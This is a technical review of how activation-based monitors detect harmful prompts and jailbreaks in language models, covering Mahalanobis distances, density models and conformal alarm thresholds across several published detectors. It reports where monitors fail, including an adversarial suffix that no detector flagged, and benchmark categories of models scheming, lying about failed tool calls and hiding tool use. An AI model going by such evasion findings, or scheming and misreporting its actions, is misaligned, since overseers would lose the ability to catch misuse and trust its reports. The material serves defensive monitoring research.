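A simpler compromise is to fit one shared covariance and a scale factor for each class. This suits a designer who expects harmful activations to vary more or less than benign ones overall, but in the same pattern. It needs only one extra number per class, which the ratio described earlier provides. It would capture the 5% difference in the examples above, but would miss most of a difference confined to 64 directions.

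### Three monitors that chose differently

*Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2026) uses one covariance for both harmful and safe prompts. Its monitor reads the hidden state at the last prompt token in each layer and compares its Mahalanobis distances to a safe mean and a harmful mean. It then combines the layers in a weighted sum, with weights chosen so that many are zero.

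They share the covariance to save memory and offer no evidence that the two classes have the same one. A shared covariance makes the rule linear, so the monitor only has to store a few vectors per layer, about 24 kilobytes for a model with 4,096 dimensions. Two separate covariances would take about 34 megabytes per layer at the same precision, or roughly 1.1 gigabytes for 32 layers. That is still much less than the 16 gigabytes they give for a typical guard model (a separate language model that screens prompts), so memory alone does not rule out separate covariances.

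The monitor was trained on WildGuardMix, a collection of plain and adversarial prompts, and tested on eight datasets of harmful prompts, most of which also contain safe ones. Average F1 was between 86 and 90 out of 100 on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, compared with 89 for the best guard model. With only 1,000 training examples, it was between 84 and 87. So few examples are far from enough to invert a covariance in 4,096 dimensions, so these results depend heavily on the stabilised inverse. On seven collections of neutral prompts, such as mathematics problems and coding instructions, the monitor flagged about 1% of prompts. Average F1 was much lower, between 64 and 77, on ToxicChat, which consists of real queries to a chatbot.

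Yang and colleagues also use a shared covariance, but their detector, AdaptiveGuard, computes distances from its own activations rather than those of the chat model it protects. AdaptiveGuard is a small GPT-2 model fine-tuned to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. The researchers fitted a safe mean, an unsafe mean and one covariance to 6,905 safe and 12,233 unsafe prompts, all shorter than 100 characters. AdaptiveGuard treats a prompt as a new kind of attack if it is far from both means.

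They set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the distances in the training data. On 1,050 jailbreaks and 954 ordinary prompts, both safe and unsafe, they report a recall of 95.5% and a precision of 96.8%, although they also state that the detector found 992 jailbreaks, which is 94.5%. At these rates, it would have flagged about 3.5% of ordinary prompts, well above the 1% that the threshold would suggest. Part of the gap may arise because distances are too small when measured on the data used for fitting, as explained earlier. The high detection rate is not due to the distance alone, because fine-tuning also included 17,176 jailbreak prompts from another collection to teach the model to score such prompts differently from ordinary ones.

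AdaptiveGuard assumes that plain safe and plain unsafe prompts share one covariance. The assumption doesn't cover jailbreaks, which have no fitted class. If it is wrong, the main effect is on how false alarms are divided between safe and unsafe prompts. Suppose safe prompts vary 10% more than unsafe ones in each of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. With a threshold that flags 1% of the combined training prompts, the detector would flag about 2.8% of safe prompts and almost no unsafe ones.

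*TrajGuard* fits separate covariances to 8,000 benign and 10,000 malicious instructions, using only 64 dimensions per layer. Each covariance therefore has 2,080 distinct entries instead of 8.4 million, and each fit has more than 100 examples per dimension. At every step of the model's answer, the monitor subtracts the distance to the malicious centre from the distance to the benign centre, then averages the result over eight layers and recent tokens.

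This score leaves out the determinant term of the likelihood ratio. With squared distances, omitting the term does not change the ranking, because it is the same for every input. The designers also set the threshold from benign scores, which accounts for the missing constant. But the paper's appendix defines the distances with a square root, and a difference between square roots can rank inputs differently from QDA.

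Reducing the activations to 64 dimensions makes separate covariances practical, but it discards information spread thinly over thousands of directions. If harmful variance is 5% higher in each of the 64 dimensions and the means are equal, even a classifier that uses the true covariances reaches an AUROC of only 0.58. The reduction also keeps the dimensions with the most variance, which may not be the ones where the classes differ.

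When the score stays high for three steps in a row, *TrajGuard* has a language model judge the partial answer. With this judge, an average of 2 to 10% of jailbreak attempts succeeded on the four main test models, compared with 52 to 75% without any defence. Removing the judge raised the added false alarm rate on one model, Vicuna-7B, from 1.0% to 18.4%. Safe questions about sensitive subjects triggered the judge an average of 0.47 times per question, compared with 0.06 for general instructions. This suggests that the benign covariance describes general instructions much better than sensitive questions.

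| Monitor | Covariance | Dimensions | Examples used for the fit | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrabąszcz and colleagues | Shared | Whole activation (4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B) | 100 up to all of WildGuardMix's training set | F1 of 86 to 90 with all the data | About 1% of neutral prompts |
| Yang and colleagues | Shared | 768 | 6,905 safe, 12,233 unsafe | 95.5% of jailbreaks | About 3.5% of ordinary prompts |
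| *TrajGuard* | Separate | 64 per layer | 8,000 benign, 10,000 malicious | 2 to 10% of attacks succeed | 1.0% with the judge, 18.4% without |

These figures can't show which of the two assumptions works better, because the monitors use activations from different points in different models, and they were tested on different attacks and scored on different errors. None of the three papers compares a shared covariance with separate ones while keeping everything else the same.

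Chrabąszcz and colleagues' other experiments give only indirect evidence. When they used the last layer alone, replacing the Mahalanobis distance with Euclidean distance lowered F1 by 6 to 10 points. This shows that a covariance is useful, but not whether each class needs its own, because both versions use the same distance measure for both classes. They also compared their shared-covariance rule on a single layer with a small neural network and two methods based on decision trees. All three can learn curved boundaries, as QDA does, but none did better on any of the four models. If the covariances had differed in a strong and easily learned way, at least one of these methods would probably have done better. All three could still have missed a small difference spread over thousands of directions.

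Yang and colleagues compared the Mahalanobis distance only with scores that use no covariance. The experiments in *TrajGuard* vary the judge, the threshold and the smoothing over time. Researchers could easily test whether separate covariances affect detection by replacing TrajGuard's two 64-dimensional covariances with a pooled one and comparing detection without the judge at the same false alarm rate.

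## Do more flexible density models detect more misuse?

More flexible density models catch more misuse than a single Gaussian on some language models and less on others. In the largest comparison, the two best alternatives raised the average detection rate at 5% false alarms from 44% to about 57%. A probe trained on labelled harmful examples reached 93%. A poor fit to benign activations therefore seems to explain only part of what the Mahalanobis distance misses. It misses much of the rest because it measures how unusual a request is, and harmful requests can look more ordinary than harmless ones.

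### How the alternatives work

A density model estimates how often benign activations fall near each point, and the monitor flags points where the estimate is low. A Gaussian mixture adds up several Gaussians, each with its own mean and variances, so it can describe separate clusters such as coding and translation requests. A normalizing flow is a neural network that reversibly transforms activations so that they follow a simple distribution. The estimated density of an activation is the simple distribution's density at the transformed point, multiplied by the factor by which the transformation expands the space around the original activation.

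Nearest-neighbour methods assume no particular distribution. They store the benign examples and measure the distance from a new activation to the k-th closest one, which is large where benign examples are scarce. The local outlier factor also accounts for how tightly the neighbours are packed, so an activation just outside a tight cluster scores higher than one at the same distance from a loose cluster.

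Sparse-feature methods start with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. The designer groups benign examples with similar features into clusters, then measures how far a new activation is from the nearest cluster.

### Six language models fitted to safe data

In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) compared most of these methods on six models. They recorded the activation at the last token of each response, so the monitor could use the answer as well as the request. The safe data contained mathematics, code, general questions and the harmless parts of safety benchmarks. The harmful data contained hateful text, requests for harmful content, and jailbreaks from eight attack methods.

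Each detector was fitted to about 165,000 safe examples. The activations have at most 4,096 dimensions, so there are at least 40 examples per dimension, and errors in the estimated covariance should only slightly reduce how well the Mahalanobis distance detects misuse. This makes the experiment a better test than most of whether a Gaussian shape suits the activations.

Chen and colleagues built two sparse-feature detectors that both divide the safe examples into clusters. The distance version keeps the 25 to 400 features most often active in safe data and adds up their differences from the nearest cluster's average. The reconstruction version learns which features are needed to reconstruct each cluster's activations, then flags an activation that those features reconstruct poorly.

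The table gives AUROC, followed by the detection rate at 5% false alarms. Both are averages over the three kinds of harm.

| Model | Mahalanobis | Gaussian mixture | Sparse, distance | Sparse, reconstruction | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.756 / 26.4% | 0.780 / 34.3% | 0.762 / 28.7% | 0.794 / 35.9% | 0.982 / 87.6% |
| Ministral-8B | 0.892 / 45.8% | 0.881 / 66.4% | 0.914 / 67.5% | 0.896 / 68.5% | 0.993 / 96.4% |
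| Llama3-8B | 0.913 / 40.9% | 0.906 / 38.1% | 0.937 / 45.7% | 0.912 / 45.0% | 0.972 / 90.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.914 / 45.8% | 0.942 / 63.9% | 0.915 / 42.9% | 0.917 / 58.1% | 0.993 / 95.7% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.843 / 42.1% | 0.925 / 72.5% | 0.900 / 53.5% | 0.919 / 71.9% | 0.990 / 94.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.901 / 64.1% | 0.861 / 62.4% | 0.856 / 26.4% | 0.904 / 64.2% | 0.983 / 94.2% |
| Average | 0.870 / 44.2% | 0.883 / 56.3% | 0.881 / 44.1% | 0.890 / 57.3% | 0.986 / 93.2% |

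The Gaussian does well on AUROC, coming within 0.04 of the best detector without labels on every model except GPT-oss-20B, where the gap is 0.08. Its detection rates are less favourable. On Ministral-8B, the mixture has a lower AUROC than the Mahalanobis distance but catches 66% of misuse, while the Mahalanobis distance catches 46%.

On average, the mixture and the reconstruction method close about a quarter of the gap in detection between the Mahalanobis distance and the probe. The gain is unreliable, since the mixture detected slightly less misuse than the Mahalanobis distance on Llama3-8B and Gemma.

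The mixture's better results don't prove that it fits safe activations better. Each of its components has a separate variance for every coordinate but no correlations between coordinates, whereas the single Gaussian has a full covariance. In 4,096 dimensions, a mixture of 100 such components has about 800,000 parameters, compared with 8.4 million for the full Gaussian. The mixture can represent separate clusters, but not all the correlations that a full covariance can.

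Chen and colleagues also chose each method's settings by AUROC, which requires harmful examples. They tried ten combinations of settings for the Mahalanobis distance and twenty for the mixture. A designer with only benign data could not choose settings this way and might see a smaller gain.

Other flexible methods generally did worse than the Gaussian. Deep SVDD trains a neural network to map safe activations close to a single point and flags activations that land far from it. Its AUROC ranged from 0.39 to 0.67 and was below chance on three of the six models. A one-class support vector machine, which draws a curved boundary around the safe data, had a higher AUROC than the Mahalanobis distance only on GPT-oss-20B.

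Describing each cluster in more detail didn't reliably help either. When Chen and colleagues gave every cluster of sparse features its own covariance, AUROC fell on four of the six models, most sharply on Qwen3-8B, from 0.915 to 0.770. They attribute the declines to poorly estimated covariances within clusters. Choosing the most active features separately for each cluster, instead of once for all the safe data, lowered the average AUROC on the five larger models from 0.904 to 0.790.

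The choice of layer had a larger effect than the choice of density model. In a test on jailbreaks alone, the distance version's AUROC on Llama3-8B ranged from 0.785 to 0.956, depending on the layer. On Gemma, its AUROC was 0.963 at layer 12 and 0.828 at the layer used in the main comparison.

### Models trained to use faulty reasoning

A normalizing flow can describe far more complicated distributions than a Gaussian can. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested one on models they had trained to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. The detectors learned from easy Alice questions and then had to distinguish difficult Bob questions from difficult Alice ones.

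The anomaly here is a change in how the model reasons rather than a harmful request, but the statistical problem is the same. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC over ten tasks was 0.741 for the Mahalanobis distance, 0.762 for the local outlier factor, and only 0.581 for the flow's density used directly. The Mahalanobis distance on the flow's output gave 0.737, almost the same as on the original activations.

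Those averages include three tasks on which Llama had not learned to behave differently for the two groups of names, so there was no change in behaviour to detect. The next table excludes these tasks, and the local outlier factor's small lead disappears.

| Task | Mahalanobis | Local outlier factor | Flow density | Mahalanobis on flow output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.489 | 0.999 |
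| Subtraction | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.426 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 0.919 | 0.882 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 1.000 | 0.915 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.964 | 1.000 | 0.497 | 0.965 |
| City populations | 0.491 | 0.581 | 0.472 | 0.475 |
| Sentiment | 0.541 | 0.488 | 0.565 | 0.553 |
| Average | 0.857 | 0.843 | 0.619 | 0.856 |

AUROC depended much more on the task than on the detector. Every method except the flow density was nearly perfect on arithmetic and close to chance on populations and sentiment. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor were correlated at 0.97. If the Gaussian's shape had caused the failures, the local outlier factor should have succeeded on some of the tasks where the Mahalanobis distance failed. A separate problem with the population task is that the correct answers were all "true" for the easy Alice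 questions and all "false" for the difficult ones.

The flow's poor density scores are weak evidence against flows in general. Johnston and colleagues trained the flow on activations from the original model, which had not yet learned the two behaviours, so its density measures how unusual an activation is for that model. The Mahalanobis distance on the flow's output instead uses a mean and covariance from the easy Alice questions, which are the right comparison.

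In the same tests, Johnston and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis distance on Llama was no better at flagging Bob prompts when the faulty rule gave a wrong answer (AUROC 0.712) than when it happened to give the right one (0.750). Detection was usually easier in an earlier version of the data with only one name in each group, probably because the detectors could recognise the name itself.

Information about the anomalies improved detection more than changing the density model did. One method used the unlabelled test questions, which the other detectors did not use for fitting, to find directions along which activations varied more than in the trusted examples. Giving those directions extra weight in the distance raised the average AUROC from 0.741 to 0.791 on Llama and from 0.816 to 0.936 on Mistral 7B. The gain depended on how the method used these questions, since repeatedly fitting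 two Gaussians to them gave only 0.778 on Mistral.

### Nearest neighbours, with and without harmful examples

Hua, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, compared the Gaussian with nearest neighbours on models that accept both images and text. They began with 414 benign examples and no harmful ones. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.994 on the hidden states of LLaVA, an open model, compared with 0.964 for a three-nearest-neighbour score. With so few examples, the Mahalanobis result depends on a stabilised covariance estimate.

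The test was easy because all benign inputs came from the same collection, so a detector could do well by recognising that collection. Hua and colleagues showed this risk in JailDAM, an earlier detector that also learns from benign data alone. When they added benign inputs from other sources, such as questions about medical images, JailDAM's AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.71. It still caught 95% of attacks, but the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 95% to 57%.

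Their own detectors are contrastive, meaning they compare an input with both benign and harmful examples. A small neural network trained on labelled examples first reduces the activation to 256 dimensions. The Mahalanobis version then fits a Gaussian to each dataset, with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage where data are scarce. Its score is the distance to the closest benign dataset minus the distance to the closest harmful one. The nearest-neighbour version uses the distance to the 50th closest benign example minus the distance to the 50th closest harmful one.

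The researchers tested on a type of attack they had left out of training and repeated each experiment 20 times. This table gives the results for the layer where each model's Mahalanobis score worked best. The false alarm and detection rates use thresholds chosen from training data.

| Model and score | AUROC | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, Mahalanobis | 0.986 | 97.2% | 15.2% |
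| LLaVA, nearest neighbour | 0.977 | 94.1% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, Mahalanobis | 0.981 | 98.2% | 24.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, nearest neighbour | 0.961 | 96.3% | 18.7% |

The Mahalanobis version had the higher AUROC on all six layers tested, by 0.01 to 0.02. The nearest-neighbour version raised fewer false alarms but also caught fewer attacks, so these rates don't favour either method. The results also don't show that the original activations are Gaussian, because the network's training rewards compact, well-separated groups, which suit a Gaussian.

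Adding harmful examples made a larger difference than changing the density model. Hua and colleagues gave JailDAM a second network trained on harmful inputs and scored each input by the difference between the two networks' errors. AUROC rose from 0.789 to 0.915.

A contrastive score can still miss unfamiliar misuse. Both versions failed on conversations that turn harmful gradually over several messages, but adding five to ten examples of such attacks to the training data produced a large improvement.

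### Distance as a second opinion

A distance-based detector may be most useful for catching what a supervised monitor has not learned to recognise. This is hard to test because most existing guard models have been trained on every well-known kind of failure. To get around this, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, trained their own guard models on about 85,000 conversations, leaving out seven kinds of failure. Their benchmark, MOOD, measures how many conversations of each excluded kind a monitor catches. Only the jailbreak set concerns misuse by a user. In the other six, the model itself misbehaves, for example by lying about a failed software call or flattering the user excessively.

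Feng and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to the guard model's activations at the last token of safe conversations. They also trained a language model on the text of safe conversations and used its perplexity as a second score. The language model is a much more flexible density model than a Gaussian, though it describes text instead of activations.

They multiplied the distance or perplexity by a weight and added it to the guard model's score. They used the largest weight that did not reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations, so the excluded failures did not influence the choice. The threshold flags 1% of ordinary safe conversations. The next table shows the share of each set that the monitor flagged when the guard model was built from Gemma 2 9B.

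| Conversations | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe kinds | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
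| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Manipulating the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of the eight unsafe sets | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Harmless conversations in Swahili | 0.0% | 10.9% | 98.4% | 97.8% |

Average recall rises from 39% to about 45%, but the gain is larger for unfamiliar failures. Over the seven excluded kinds alone, recall rises from 31% to 39%. The average gain is smaller because it includes the familiar kinds, which the guard model already catches.

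Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with five other guard models. Adding the Mahalanobis distance gave higher average recall than adding perplexity on five of the six models. These results provide no evidence that the more flexible density detects more misuse. They also do not show how well the distance would work alone, because Feng and colleagues tested it only in combination with a guard model.

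Perplexity averages over every token, so one improper software call in a long conversation barely changes it. A better language model would not necessarily fix this weakness. Perplexity helped more in detecting flattery, which affects many tokens.

The distance raised average recall by 6.0 points when computed from the guard model's activations, but by only 0.6 points when computed from the original Gemma model's. Training the guard model to separate safe from unsafe conversations apparently also made unfamiliar failures stand out more.

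With the distance included, the monitor flagged 98% of the Swahili conversations, which were translations of ordinary safe ones, but only 2% of the insecure code. A change of language increased the distance far more than a security flaw in a program did.

Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the distance reduced false alarms on Swahili to 7.6% without lowering average recall. A simple calculation suggests why so few examples can help. Suppose Swahili shifts every activation by δ along one direction in which other conversations barely vary. If m of the n fitted examples are in Swahili, the variance in that direction is at least about (m/n)δ², so the direction adds at most about n/m to a Swahili conversation's D², however large δ is. With 20 Swahili examples out of 50,000, for instance, the limit would be about 2,500.

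This repair would also make harmful requests in Swahili look less unusual, so detecting them would depend largely on the guard model.

### Why a more accurate density can rank harm worse

As explained earlier, the best ranking of inputs uses the likelihood ratio p_H(x)/p_B(x), which cannot be estimated from benign data alone. A detector with a more accurate benign density can therefore catch less misuse than one with a less accurate density. Suppose each prompt is represented by a single number, and 96% of benign prompts follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other 4% are questions from people defending computer networks, which cluster around 6 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Hacking requests are so similar to those questions that they have the same distribution.

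A single Gaussian fitted to all the benign prompts has a mean of 0.24, so the security cluster is the part of the data farthest from the mean. At a 5% false alarm rate, a monitor that uses this Gaussian flags the whole cluster and catches every hacking request. But the security questions are close together, so the exact benign density is high at the centre of the cluster, about the same as at 1.3 in the main group. A monitor that uses the exact density catches only 14% of hacking requests at the same false alarm rate.

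The Gaussian detects more misuse here by accident, and it also flags every legitimate security question. In the earlier example with benign clusters at −3 and 3, the exact density does better if harmful prompts lie at 0. The exact density is very low there, so the prompts can be detected, while the Gaussian gives them its lowest anomaly scores.

Density also depends on the coordinates used to describe the data. In one dimension, a designer could replace every activation with its percentile among benign prompts. Benign data would then be spread evenly between 0 and 100, so their exact density would be the same throughout that range and could not rank activations. No information would be lost, because the designer could convert each percentile back into the original value. The likelihood ratio would not change, because the conversion multiplies both of its densities by the same factor. Even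 if a flexible model estimated density exactly, its densities would therefore not be a neutral measure of abnormality.

Chen and colleagues prove a similar result about distances. In their construction, safe and harmful inputs differ in one feature and have the same distribution in many weak, rarely active ones. Distance from the true safe average separates the classes perfectly when it is computed from the informative feature alone, but when it is computed from all the features, its AUROC approaches 0.5 as the number of weak features grows. A designer would need to know which features are informative, and cannot get that from an accurate description of safe data.

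### Is the Gaussian good enough?

The small differences in AUROC could mean that a Gaussian describes benign activations well enough for monitoring, or that any density model soon reaches a limit because unusual and harmful are different properties, or both could be partly true. But on GPT-oss-20B, the Mahalanobis distance caught 42% of misuse and the mixture caught 73%, so the Gaussian is not good enough for every model.

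A calibration experiment by Chen and colleagues supports the idea of a limit. They added sentence-completion questions and ordinary requests for help, two kinds of harmless text that the detectors had not seen. At a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe examples, the distance version of their sparse-feature detector flagged between 12% and 92% of the new text, depending on the model. With the new text included among the safe examples, its AUROC was between 0.27 and 0.75.

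They then adjusted the scores using labels for about 3,100 harmful examples and 540 new harmless ones, 1% of each group. For each cluster c, they replaced the score s with a_c s + b_c, choosing the two constants to separate harmful from harmless examples, and kept the clusters and distances the same. AUROC rose to between 0.96 and 0.99, and the detector flagged at most 4% of the new harmless text.

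The original scores therefore contained most of the information needed to separate the classes, but a larger distance did not mean the same thing in every cluster, because every model had some clusters in which harmful examples were closer to the centre than safe ones. A better model of the benign density would not reveal which clusters these are. The experiment did not include the Mahalanobis distance. Its labels came from the same collections as the test examples, so an unfamiliar kind of misuse or harmless text could still cause errors.

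The same caution applies to the probe's 93% detection rate, because the probe had labelled examples of the harms in the test. In MOOD, guard models caught 91% of unsafe conversations of familiar kinds but only 31% of those of the excluded kinds. Labels close most of the gap for known misuse, and a distance can add some protection against new kinds, as it did for jailbreaks.

An attacker can also produce harmful answers without making the activations look unusual. Chen and colleagues used an existing attack to add text to 50 harmful requests so that the model would stop refusing them. The attack succeeded on 49 requests with Llama3-8B and 47 with Qwen2-1.5B. The distance version of their sparse-feature detector flagged none of them, even though the attack was not designed to lower the detector's score.

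## How should the alarm threshold be set when the Gaussian is wrong?

A designer can set the threshold using the scores of held-out benign prompts, which were not used to fit the monitor. The false alarm rate is then close to its target whatever the shape of the distribution, as long as live benign prompts come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. If they differ, the false alarm rate can rise far more than it would from sampling error. Because misuse is rare, nearly all alarms can be false even when the monitor meets its target.

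### Ranking a prompt against held-out ones

A chi-square threshold, such as the one Zhang and colleagues use for game-playing agents, needs no data beyond what was used to fit the Gaussian, but heavy tails can make it wrong. In the earlier example where the scale of activations varies by 10%, a threshold meant to flag 5% of benign prompts flags 36%. The designer can instead score some fresh benign prompts and choose the threshold that 5% of their scores exceed. This flags about 5% of benign prompts even in that example, because the fresh prompts vary in scale just as live ones do. It doesn't improve how well the scores rank misuse above benign prompts.

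Conformal prediction turns this idea into an exact guarantee. The designer sets aside n benign prompts as a calibration set and scores them. A new prompt with score s gets the conformal p-value

p = (1 + number of calibration scores that are at least s) / (n + 1),

and the monitor raises an alarm if p is at most α, the target false alarm rate. With 200 calibration prompts and a target of 10%, it raises an alarm when at most 19 calibration scores are as high as the new one.

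The guarantee is that a benign prompt triggers an alarm with probability at most α. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard argument. Suppose the new prompt and the 200 calibration prompts are exchangeable, meaning every ordering is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 201 ranks, and only the top 20 trigger an alarm, so the probability is 20/201, or 9.95%. Ties can only lower this probability. Without ties, it falls short of α by less than 1/(n + 1), as *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) notes.

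The argument uses only ranks, so it holds for a probe and for D², even when the covariance in D² is poorly estimated. The designer must fix the score before looking at the calibration set. The prompts are exchangeable if they are all independent draws from one distribution, but not if traffic changes after the designer collects the calibration set, or if that set contains many prompts from a few users while live prompts come from others.

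An ordinary quantile gives nearly the same threshold as the conformal rule unless the calibration set is small. For a 1% target with 200 prompts, a designer might put the threshold halfway between the second and third highest scores, which gives an expected rate of about 1.2%. The conformal rule puts it at the second highest score, which lowers the expected rate to 1.0%.

Bista and colleagues point out that the guarantee does not cover the detection rate or fairness between groups. At a 5% false alarm rate, a monitor could flag every prompt in a language that makes up 5% of traffic and still meet its target. No guarantee of this kind covers inputs chosen to evade the detector.

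A monitor that scores every token must also account for the number of tokens. If each token has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the tokens are independent, about 99% of benign 500-token prompts will trigger at least one. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* addresses the same problem in robot monitors, which produce a score at every step of a task. It ranks the highest score in a new run among the highest scores from successful calibration runs, so the guarantee applies to the whole run. A language model monitor could do the same with the highest score in each prompt or conversation.

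Bista and colleagues compared conformal thresholds with ordinary ones on phishing and spam emails, using 2,000 legitimate emails for calibration and a 1% target. When a fine-tuned BERT model scored the emails, the ordinary threshold flagged 0.8% of legitimate ones and the conformal threshold 0.6%. The difference was much larger with Claude Sonnet 4, because it gave only 11 distinct scores and a threshold has to flag or pass all emails with the same score. The ordinary threshold flagged 4.0% of legitimate emails and the conformal threshold 0.8%, but recall fell from 94% to 88% with the conformal threshold. D² almost never produces ties, so the BERT result is the better guide to an activation monitor.

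### How many calibration examples are enough?

The conformal guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, so the false alarm rate with any one set can exceed α. If the scores are independent and have no ties, the actual rate follows a beta distribution across calibration sets, with parameters k and n + 1 − k, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. Its standard deviation is roughly √(α(1 − α)/n).

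| Calibration prompts | Standard deviation at a 10% target | At a 1% target | At a 0.1% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.1 points | 0.70 points | No alarm possible |
| 1,000 | 0.95 points | 0.31 points | 0.10 points |
| 10,000 | 0.30 points | 0.10 points | 0.03 points |
| 100,000 | 0.09 points | 0.03 points | 0.01 points |

With 200 calibration prompts and a 10% target, about 95% of calibration sets give an actual false-alarm rate between 6% and 14%. At a 1% target, the designer needs about 10,000 prompts to reduce the standard deviation of the actual rate to a tenth of the target. A conformal monitor with a 1% target can never raise an alarm if it has fewer than 99 calibration prompts, because the smallest possible p-value with n prompts is 1/(n + 1).

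These numbers depend on the target rate, not the dimension of the activations. So a calibration set of 10,000 is large enough for a 1% target in 4,096 dimensions, although fitting a good covariance takes many more examples.

Bista and colleagues drew smaller calibration sets from their 2,000 emails and measured how much the false alarm rate varied. With BERT and a 1% target, the rate averaged 0.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points for sets of 100 and 0.2 points for sets of 1,000. They recommend at least 1,000 examples, which prevents gross errors, but the table shows the actual rate could still easily be a third higher or lower than intended.

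A designer who wants to be confident of staying under the target can use a stricter rule. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* also tests candidate thresholds with exact binomial probabilities. At 95% confidence, with a 10% target and 200 calibration prompts, a threshold passes only if it flags at most 12 prompts, or 6%. If the true rate were 10%, so few alarms would occur only about 3% of the time. The stricter rule lowers the detection rate.

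### Leave-one-out scores

Examples held out for calibration cannot be used to fit the monitor, which is a drawback when benign examples are scarce. Leave-one-out scoring uses every example for both fitting and calibration. The designer removes one example, fits the monitor to the rest, scores the removed example, and repeats this for every example. The threshold is then a quantile of these scores.

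With a full covariance and no shrinkage, the designer can calculate leave-one-out distances without refitting. If an example's D² is f when it is included in the fit, its leave-one-out D² is approximately f/(1 − f/n). This corrects the shortfall in fitted distances described earlier, and it holds for any distribution because it follows from algebra alone.

The exact conformal guarantee doesn't hold for leave-one-out scores, because each score comes from a slightly different detector than the one that scores live prompts. This matters little with hundreds of examples. The error is larger if some of the monitor's statistics still include the example the designer meant to leave out, which may have happened in the best-documented monitor of this kind.

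### The false alarms of Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting

Min and colleagues call their one-class detector Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting. They reason that a normal prompt's hidden state changes smoothly from layer to layer, whereas an attack forces abrupt changes. The detector scores the change at each layer using only coordinate variances, standardises each score using its mean and standard deviation over the 200 clean examples, and combines the scores in a second Mahalanobis distance with a Ledoit–Wolf covariance. If this distance exceeds the threshold, the system returns a fixed safe message before the model produces any text.

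The threshold is the 90th percentile of leave-one-out scores, which targets a false alarm rate of 10%. The next table gives the percentage of prompts flagged. The first five rows are for unmodified models.

| Prompts | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN jailbreaks | 92 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Jailbreaks with optimised gibberish suffixes | 65.5 | 84.5 | 99 | 99 |
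| Softer role-play jailbreaks | 62 | 100 | 94 | 100 |
| Harmful requests without a jailbreak | 27 | 65 | 61 | 92 |
| Clean prompts | 13.0 | 16.5 | 17.0 | 22.0 |
| Clean prompts, average over backdoored models | 12.5 | 15.2 | 14.8 | 15.7 |

The detector also caught every prompt injection that inserted a text instruction into an email or a coding question. It caught all malicious code injected into emails, but its detection rate for malicious code injected into coding questions ranged from 43% on Llama-3-8B to 100% on Qwen2.5-14B. On backdoored models, the detector reduced the average attack success rate from nearly 100% to between 0.7% and 4.2%, excluding two models that showed the backdoor behaviour even on clean prompts.

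Qwen2.5-14B has the highest detection rates partly because it has the highest false alarm rate. But its AUROC on harmful requests without a jailbreak is 0.94, compared with 0.65 for Llama-3-8B, so the two groups of prompts are also easier to separate in the larger model.

Min and colleagues attribute the excess false alarms to "finite-sample variance" with 200 examples. They tested each backdoored model separately on about 200 clean prompts. The threshold and the measurement each had a sampling error of 2.1 points, for a combined error of about 3 points per test. Variance alone should produce errors in both directions, so around half of the 56 tests should have had false alarm rates below 10%. Only two did, one was exactly 10%, and the other 53 were higher. The average across all 56 was about 14.5%.

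If the 56 tests shared the same calibration prompts, one unlucky sample could have raised the rate in most of them. That explanation works less well for the prompt injection tests, which used five-fold cross-validation on 100 clean prompts. Each prompt was used for calibration in four rounds and for testing in one, so the effect of an unlucky draw should largely cancel out. The rate still exceeded the target in all eight combinations of model and task, ranging from 13% to 19% and averaging 15%. Interpolating the percentile in the usual way accounts for about 1 percentage point of the excess with 80 calibration prompts, and less than half a point with 200.

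One possible cause is an incomplete leave-one-out step. Min and colleagues say they refit the Ledoit–Wolf covariance without each example, but they don't mention refitting the means and standard deviations of the coordinates or of the layer scores. If those estimates still included the example, its layer scores would be too small. For Gaussian coordinates and 200 examples, the average squared layer score is 0.995d for an example in the fit and 1.015d for a fresh prompt, a gap of about 2%.

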